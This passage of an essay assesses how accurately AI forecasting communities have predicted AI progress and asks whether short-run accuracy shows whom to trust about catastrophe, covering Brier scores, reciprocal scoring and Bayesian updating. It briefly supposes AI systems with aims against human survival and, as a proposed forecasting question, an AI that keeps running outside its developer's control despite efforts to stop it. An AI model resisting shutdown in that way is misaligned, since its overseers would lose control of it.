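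A third example uses a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 80% "time horizon" is the length of software task that a system completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year.

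Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. However, Todd says most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

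In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. On the time-horizon question, however, superforecasters were slightly closer than experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. By spring 2026, superforecasters had become less cautious on at least some questions.

The panel's organisers have also made mistakes. They asked members to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but first reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. These are different, because someone who expects slow progress may still think that a quarter of their colleagues will call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger, titotal, explained the error and the institute revised its report.

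### Academic machine-learning researchers

The best evidence on academic researchers comes from surveys of people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four, carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents predict when AI will reach various milestones and whether its effects will be good or bad, and they estimate the risk of human extinction.

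AI researchers' earliest survey forecasts seemed to hold up well. In 2016, 352 respondents gave dates for 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those predictions with events and found that, taken together, they were "just right", expecting neither too much progress nor too little.

Their successors were far too cautious about mathematics. One milestone was solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 respondents thought this was 27 years away, or around 2050. In December 2024, a new sample of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,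 one of the Millennium problems. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The typical researcher's forecast, made less than two years before the event, was off by about 28 years. LEAP's experts did only a little better in 2025, when they gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, for a Brier score of 0.81. Todd had said 7%.

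The survey medians are not a full track record. A median of 2054 means the typical respondent saw an even chance by that year, but researchers cannot infer from it what probability the same person would have given to 2026. The answers may also have been hasty. Respondents in 2023 put an even chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, three years before they expected a Millennium problem to be solved. The combination is odd, although both answers could be right, because machines could outperform humans without solving problems that humans had not solved either.

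News reports often mix forecasts about AI with opinions that no outcome can test. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This is a preference about policy, so it cannot count for or against the researchers' accuracy.

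### Forecasters close to the AI safety community

No organisation has scored the forecasts of a representative sample of AI safety researchers. The nearest substitute is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, most respondents heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

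Respondents answered seven numerical questions, and some added a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Ideally, about 80% of these ranges would contain the result.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
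| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was very close to the result for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. OSWorld is harder to judge because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the result. That looks like good calibration, but with only seven outcomes, a surprise on one could change the figure a lot.

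The group's near-perfect median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath also overstates its accuracy, because it combined underestimates from earlier respondents with overestimates from later ones. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, raising the reported record from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) points out that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overestimated the result by about ten percentage points.

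The survey also had questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many respondents doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

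Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Their median forecast was only about half the true figure, even though they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone. Many expected revenue to grow two- to threefold. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct one would have given $19.2 billion, not $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were also much too low on revenue, though somewhat too high on benchmarks.

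Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of 413 ranked entrants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three are on the staff of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discloses that another staff member, Eli Lifland, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. The 2026 edition of the survey, which closed to entries in January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up software work. Its final scores won't be available until the end of the year.

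The choice of questions helped this group too. The organisers were interested in whether AI would soon automate AI research, so most of their benchmark questions were about skills such as coding. People who had followed those benchmarks closely would have had an advantage. The survey had no questions on topics such as court cases about biased algorithms or the working conditions of data labellers.

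### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company whose AI systems automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence before the end of 2027. The project included many specific figures so that it could later check whether events were matching the forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates a pace of progress for each quantitative prediction in the scenario. If the scenario has a benchmark improving by a certain amount in six months and the improvement takes a year, the pace is 0.5. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted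 $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a pace of 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category so that computing power, the subject of seven predictions, would not dominate. For METR's time horizon, the pace was 104% measured against a corrected forecast and 66% against the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Outsiders may reasonably prefer to hold them to the published graph.

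By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress could explain part of the increase, but the project had also changed its list of predictions. It dropped older ones, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done poorly. It had reasons for removing forecasts whose dates had passed, but the change makes the increase hard to interpret.

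The Chinese government has not merged the country's leading AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. The authors also concede that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached the level of security that the scenario gave its fictional company. They say their biggest numerical error was overestimating public interest in AI, though they suspect that they chose a poor measure of it. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. This is a natural mistake for people who spend much of their time discussing AI and expect others to become alarmed.

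Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, though its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the scenario describes a single future without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Todd notes that it represented the authors' most likely course of events, not their median forecast. Lifland's median date for AI that codes better than any human was 2030, later than in the scenario. Readers who judge the authors by the scenario alone will think they expected faster progress than they did.

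An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted very fast progress. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged its rough projection of about $100 billion a year in AI revenue to be well behind schedule, citing spring figures of more than $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic. On Todd's numbers, the two companies together had reached $100 billion by July, which shows that grades given before a forecast comes due can go out of date within months.

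People around the safety community have sometimes underestimated AI as well as overestimated it. *2025 in AI predictions* records Jessica Taylor's prediction that language models would probably still fail some word puzzles that are easy for people. Taylor later marked it false and admitted underestimating the models, especially those trained to reason.

### Company leaders

Todd finds that company leaders were usually the only group to overestimate AI progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

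By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had given final grades to five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.

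Both verdicts could be fair. A list of hits and misses treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that is decades off. Todd's rule gives credit for near misses, but it allows up to three times the stated delay, which is generous enough to make many bad forecasts count as correct. The ledger is also tiny, and its compilers pick "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be among the boldest.

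Leaders' most important claims can't be judged yet, and many are too vague to score. Amodei said in January 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. He has also said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, but "could" is as hard to grade as the futurists' "may". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AGI may arrive in five to ten years. Leaders also have some control over the outcome when they predict what their own companies will build. None of them has published enough dated probabilities to allow a comparison with superforecasters.

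### Sceptics and AI ethics scholars

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has the largest forecasting record among the sceptics. He doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI, which is different from thinking that AI is harmless. In *Review of past predictions* (2025), Marcus made 25 predictions for the year and contrasted them with Musk's claim about superhuman AI, on which Marcus was right. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct.

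Several of the predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) were bets that little would change. They included modest or non-existent profits from AI models, very little American regulation to protect consumers, and safety institutes with little legal power. The XPT's no-change formula did well for similar reasons. Marcus may have had good reasons for each prediction, but someone with no knowledge of AI could have got many of them right. He also gave no probabilities. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have expected to get about 15 out of 17 right, so getting 16 right is consistent with good calibration.

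A larger study reached a similar verdict. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT grade them against the evidence available in March 2026. Among the claims they could check, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. Both models come from companies he often criticises, which makes bias in his favour less likely. But Marcus repeats himself, so the claims amount to far fewer than 2,218 independent tests.

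The grading also came before AI's main results in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict them, in July 2025. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's broader claims about progress remain disputed. He wrote that many people would agree that simply making models larger had reached diminishing returns, while Todd counts four sources of improvement, including larger training runs, and thinks all four have kept working. Neither said in advance what measurement would settle the dispute.

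The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, compared with 94% for Marcus's confident predictions. As with the Hacker News predictions, these rates don't mean much without probabilities for the individual predictions.

AI ethics scholars have no comparable record. None of these tournaments, surveys or trackers scores them as a group, and no collection of their dated predictions matches even Marcus's list. Much of their work documents harms that have already occurred, so it often contains no forecast to grade. They also make claims about the future, such as which uses of AI will entrench discrimination, but nobody has turned enough of these into questions with deadlines to score the group. Sceptics as a group have no score either,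 and Marcus's record doesn't show how well accelerationists, or researchers who think people can always switch AI off, make forecasts.

The table sets out how far each record goes.

| Group | Questions | Direction of error | Size of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | XPT questions on AI tests; LEAP questions on time horizons and revenue | Too low on AI progress | Part of the XPT's 169 participants; 60 in LEAP |
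| Domain experts | The same XPT questions; LEAP questions on mathematics, coding and time horizons | Too low, but less so than superforecasters in the XPT | Part of the XPT's 169 participants; 339 in LEAP |
| Academic machine-learning researchers | Date when AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Too late by about 28 years | More than 1,000 |
| Forecasters close to the AI safety community | AI Digest's questions on 2025 | Mixed on benchmarks; too low on revenue and biological risk; too high on public concern | 421, self-selected |
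| Authors of *AI 2027* | Their scenario's figures for 2025 and 2026 | Too fast overall; too low on revenue | One scenario, with 15 numerical predictions in the first grading |
| Company leaders | Prominent public claims | Too early | Three settled claims in the ledger |
| Sceptics | Marcus's confident predictions for 2025; his view of AI in mathematics | Mostly right by his own count; too low on mathematics | One person, 17 predictions |
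| AI ethics scholars | None scored as a group | Unknown | None |

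## Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about catastrophe?

The AI experts in the XPT predicted AI's recent test results more accurately than the superforecasters did, and they were also more worried. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. If the experts better understood where AI was going, perhaps everyone should move towards their view of the danger.

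People who think short-run accuracy shows whom to trust about catastrophe argue that forecasting AI well requires understanding it. They add that AI has to be very capable before it can cause a catastrophe, so anyone who expected slow progress had a reason not to worry that has since proved wrong. Some XPT participants had argued that larger models might stop improving and that advanced AI would need new breakthroughs.

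Their opponents reply that catastrophe depends on much more than capability. AI systems would need aims that conflict with human survival and the means to pursue those aims, and people would have to fail to stop the systems. Sceptics in the XPT stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places. The worried participants answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once. A good record of forecasting mathematics benchmarks does little to settle that argument.

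Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives an example from the safety community. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He did worse on politics and culture. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and neither happened as he predicted. Nardo argues that extending trend lines can predict capabilities but not how the public will react to an AI accident or whether America and China will negotiate. This is one forecaster's record, but it is a reason to doubt that skill at technical questions carries over to political and cultural ones.

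### What the correlations can rule out

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15. For the 29 AI experts who estimated extinction risk, the range is −0.37 to 0.37. The XPT therefore makes it unlikely that accurate forecasters in general are much more worried, or much calmer, than inaccurate ones. It can't rule out a weak link between accuracy and worry, or even a moderate one among AI experts.

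Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and estimates of tiny risks can be very unstable. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but had no test to confirm it.

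Suppose real skill accounts for 30% of the variation in accuracy scores, and settled opinion for 80% of the variation in risk estimates. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.30 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15, which is close to the smallest correlation the XPT could detect.

Accuracy could still matter even if its true correlation with risk estimates were zero. If the best forecasters all gave a middling estimate while the worst scattered far above and below it, the correlation would be zero, but the best forecasters might still be the ones to trust. The XPT measured whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of risk, but no one can check yet whether their estimates were better.

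Another commenter on the same announcement offered evidence for the worried side. The forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd were among the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that social ties between these forecasters could explain their agreement.

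The AI Digest survey, in which people with short and long timelines scored about equally, is weak evidence for a different reason. Half of its respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "long" group expected it in the 2030s. The survey included hardly anyone who thought human-level AI was many decades away, so it mainly compared people who expected it soon with people who expected it slightly later.

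The survey also had 421 respondents but only five benchmark outcomes. More respondents would show more precisely which group did better on those five benchmarks, but not which would do better on the next five. If one group were the better judge of 70% of benchmarks, and the benchmarks were independent, that group would still lose on at least three out of five about one time in six.

Benchmark forecasts may also miss the real disagreement. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They differ largely over how much a high benchmark score means for the wider world. Two such people could make the same benchmark forecasts, get the same accuracy scores and still disagree about nearly everything that matters for risk.

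### How much four surprises should change

Bayes' rule shows how far the XPT's AI results should move a neutral observer. Suppose the observer starts by giving equal odds to two pictures of AI progress, the experts' and the superforecasters'. After each result, the observer multiplies the odds by the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave. For MATH that ratio is 21.4/9.3, or 2.3. For MMLU it is 3.5, for QuALITY 2.2 and for Olympiad gold 3.7. Together they give

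2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would make the observer more than 98% confident in the experts' picture. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the four results are independent under each picture, and they aren't, because all four depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four results has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. If the experts give fast progress a 30% probability and the superforecasters give it 11%, their forecasts for any single result would be about 25% and 10%, which closely match the real averages.

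The chance of all four results is 0.8⁴, or 41%, if progress is fast, and practically zero if it is slow. The experts would therefore give the whole set a probability of 0.30 × 0.41, or 12%, and the superforecasters 0.11 × 0.41, or 4.5%. Although the forecasts for each question are almost the same as before, the ratio between the two groups' probabilities falls from 65 to 2.7, and the observer's confidence in the experts' picture falls from 98% to 73%.

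Multiplying a group's average probabilities as though one person held them can also give the wrong result. If one member of a two-person group gives each of two independent events a 90% chance and the other gives each 10%, the group average is 50% for each event. Multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance that both occur. But the members' own probabilities that both occur are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The XPT did not publish each group's probability that all four AI results would occur together, and the separate averages are not enough to calculate it.

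The ratio of 65 also leaves out climate technology, where the superforecasters were more accurate. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to find out who understands AI, but not if it is to find out who has better judgement in general.

Most of the remaining evidence is lost in the inference from who understands AI progress better to who understands extinction risk better. How much is left depends on the chance that the same group is better at both. If that chance is 50%, being right about progress is no evidence of being right about extinction risk. The table shows the weighted average of the two groups' extinction estimates after the update, starting from equal trust in both.

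| Chance that the better group on progress is also better on danger | Average extinction estimate if the evidence is 2.7 to 1 | Average extinction estimate if the evidence is 65 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 55% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

If the connection is weak, even overwhelming evidence about progress has little effect on the odds of danger. At 55%, certainty that the experts had the better picture of progress would change those odds by a factor of only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. People who cite the experts' record are assuming a percentage near the bottom row, while their critics are assuming one near the top. The XPT results cannot be used to tell which assumption is right, because the percentage in the first column depends on arguments about what makes AI dangerous.

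### Substitutes for waiting

Ordinary scoring fails for forecasts of extinction because nobody would be left to collect the reward. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promising to pay for accuracy afterwards. The firm can pay only if it survives, so the employee earns the most by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever the true risk.

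Researchers have therefore looked for something else to score. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into independent groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If all the forecasters expect the others to work hard and report honestly, each should predict that the other group's median will match their own best forecast of the event.

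The method can reward forecasters for agreeing on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine an organiser asking three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

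In their main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten topics. Participants rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann points out that participants predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, although the method is meant to have them predict one another's. The experiment therefore shows that people make better short-term forecasts when they try to match a skilled group, but not that two groups can correct each other's errors about the distant future. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

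Someone who knows something the others don't may also do best to ignore it. Lehmann gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but answers "lynx" because others are unlikely to know the exact species. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less in a community whose members read the same few forums, because they will tend to miss the same things.

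A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased, and would then have to predict that bias. Karger and colleagues answer that organisers should choose forecasters with strong records, because others will expect them to be unbiased. For AI extinction, this answer is circular because it assumes that a strong record on short-run questions makes someone reliable about catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

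The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The institute calls success at these predictions "intersubjective accuracy", and participants who did better on it gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, although that group was only five people.

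These results support the sceptics less than they seem to. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The institute and Hadshar suggest this is because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They also report some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether those people also make better long-range ones.

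When a whole group makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake, as the Olympiad question shows. In 2022, someone could have predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025, and given the same forecast themselves. They would have had a perfect score for predicting superforecasters but a Brier score of 0.95 for predicting AI.

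Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognised in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and have few good proxies for long-run outcomes. The two sides can still use real outcomes as evidence if they agree on early indicators, which are nearer events that would change their minds. Worried experts and sceptical forecasters tried to do this in a later Forecasting Research Institute project, which was limited to questions resolving by 2030.

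An indicator is useful if it is more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose both sides agree that an event has a 60% chance of happening if AI will eventually cause extinction and a 20% chance if it won't. If the event happens, each side should triple its odds of extinction. Someone at 3% would rise to about 8.5%, and someone at 0.38% to about 1.1%. But the event would not show which of them had better judgement, because they had agreed on what it would mean. To test their judgement, they would need to make different forecasts of the event itself, which is hard to arrange. According to a passage from the XPT report that one commenter quoted, the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

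Conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") can separate disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful from disagreement about what it will do then. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without that condition. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI thus reduced the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%, a gap of little more than twofold. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how long after AGI a disaster might come. These figures are rough, since at most 23 experts answered and the survey worded its extinction questions differently from the tournament.

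The survey also weakens the claim that AI progress matters only as evidence about whom to trust. The superforecasters' own answers imply that they should worry more if AGI becomes more likely, even if they give the experts' opinions no weight.

Conditional answers are easy to misread as claims about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a question about how many people will die of COVID-19 if a government requires masks. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, someone might think catastrophe is more likely if governments pause AI development, because the most likely reason for a pause would be a frightening accident. Asking what would happen if a government acted immediately, with everything else unchanged, avoids this confusion. But the answer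 can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the pause.

### AI forecasters as a yardstick

There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems can forecast as well as the best people on questions with near deadlines. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Such systems might seem like good judges of the debate about AI risk, since they have no careers in AI safety or AI ethics to protect.

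In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from superforecasters who had worked largely alone in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. It also noted that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and asked whether the leading systems were also copying the market. Good Judgment works with superforecasters for paying clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

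Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. To calculate the head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25.

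Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it then reached −0.26, a difference of about 0.3% in probability and far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of the ten best bots scored nearly as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding more bots does not always improve the forecast.

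AI forecasters could therefore be a useful benchmark for questions that resolve within months. Every community's forecasts could be compared, for little money, with forecasts the same AI system made on the same day. But AI forecasters, like superforecasters, have a track record only on short-run questions, and nobody has shown that accuracy on those questions carries over to forecasts about catastrophe.

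Forecasters' record is also worst on AI, where a way to settle disagreements is most needed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In tests about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

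Researchers are testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to an old save, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them check the forecasts, but a system that predicts well in a game may still be wrong about a technology with no precedent.

AI forecasters aren't clearly neutral either. They were trained on text that includes the AI-risk debate, and some of the best come from companies with a stake in it. If a model's estimate of extinction risk agrees with the safety community's, the estimate may come from reasoning about the problem or from the community's opinions in the training data. As Goldman warned about followers, agreement adds little if it comes from the same source. A more modest use of AI forecasters would be to check a community's estimates for contradictions, such as a higher probability of extinction by 2050 than by 2100.

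### What could be known by 2030

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight, and whether they differed from other participants in their views on existential risk. If they did well over both periods, the case for relying on track records will be stronger, though still incomplete. There will be little reason to expect short-run accuracy to predict accuracy about 2100 if it doesn't predict accuracy over eight years.

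Some of the questions about 2030 concern the economy more than AI's test scores. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, American spending on computer research, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These questions test whether people who foresaw better models also foresaw how those models would affect the world.

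The question of whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists will be informative mainly if he does. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99 to 91).

Questions about danger would help more than further questions about capability. Forecasters could predict whether, by the end of 2029, an AI system will have kept running for a month on computers outside its developer's control despite efforts to stop it. They could predict whether a major AI accident will lead to binding limits within a year, or whether America and China will sign an agreement restricting the most advanced systems. The communities would need to publish their forecasts now, along with how much each outcome would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

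## The case for judging communities by how they revise and correct

Many of the questions that divide AI-risk communities will not resolve before 2030, and no one can ever usefully score a forecast of extinction. But new models come out every few weeks, and critics find mistakes in published work. Some people then change their estimates or correct the mistakes, and others do neither. An observer can record these responses now, without knowing who is right about catastrophe.

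Advocates of judging communities by how they revise and correct argue that this approach depends less on luck than scoring forecasts does. One unlikely event can ruin a good forecaster's score, but people have more control over how they react to it. The approach also covers communities that rarely make forecasts, such as AI ethics scholars, who have almost no record of dated predictions but publish factual claims, some of which turn out to be wrong. A community that reliably finds its errors should also become more accurate over time, even if it starts out badly mistaken.

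In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) apply a similar argument to employers. Newly hired analysts have no track record, and questions about disruptive technologies may take decades to resolve, so managers need earlier signs of skill. The way people revise their forecasts might be one such sign.

### How much beliefs should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of whether someone's beliefs move by the right amount. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what a piece of news meant, which is useful when two sides read the same news differently.

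The test compares movement in a person's stated probability, p, with the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is sure either way. If someone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

The proof is short. Let p be today's belief and q tomorrow's. A Bayesian's expected value of q is p, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The expected squared change is therefore

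E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The expected movement in belief and the expected reduction in uncertainty are equal at every step, so they are also equal over any number of steps. If the question eventually resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole series is p(1 − p), where p is the starting belief.

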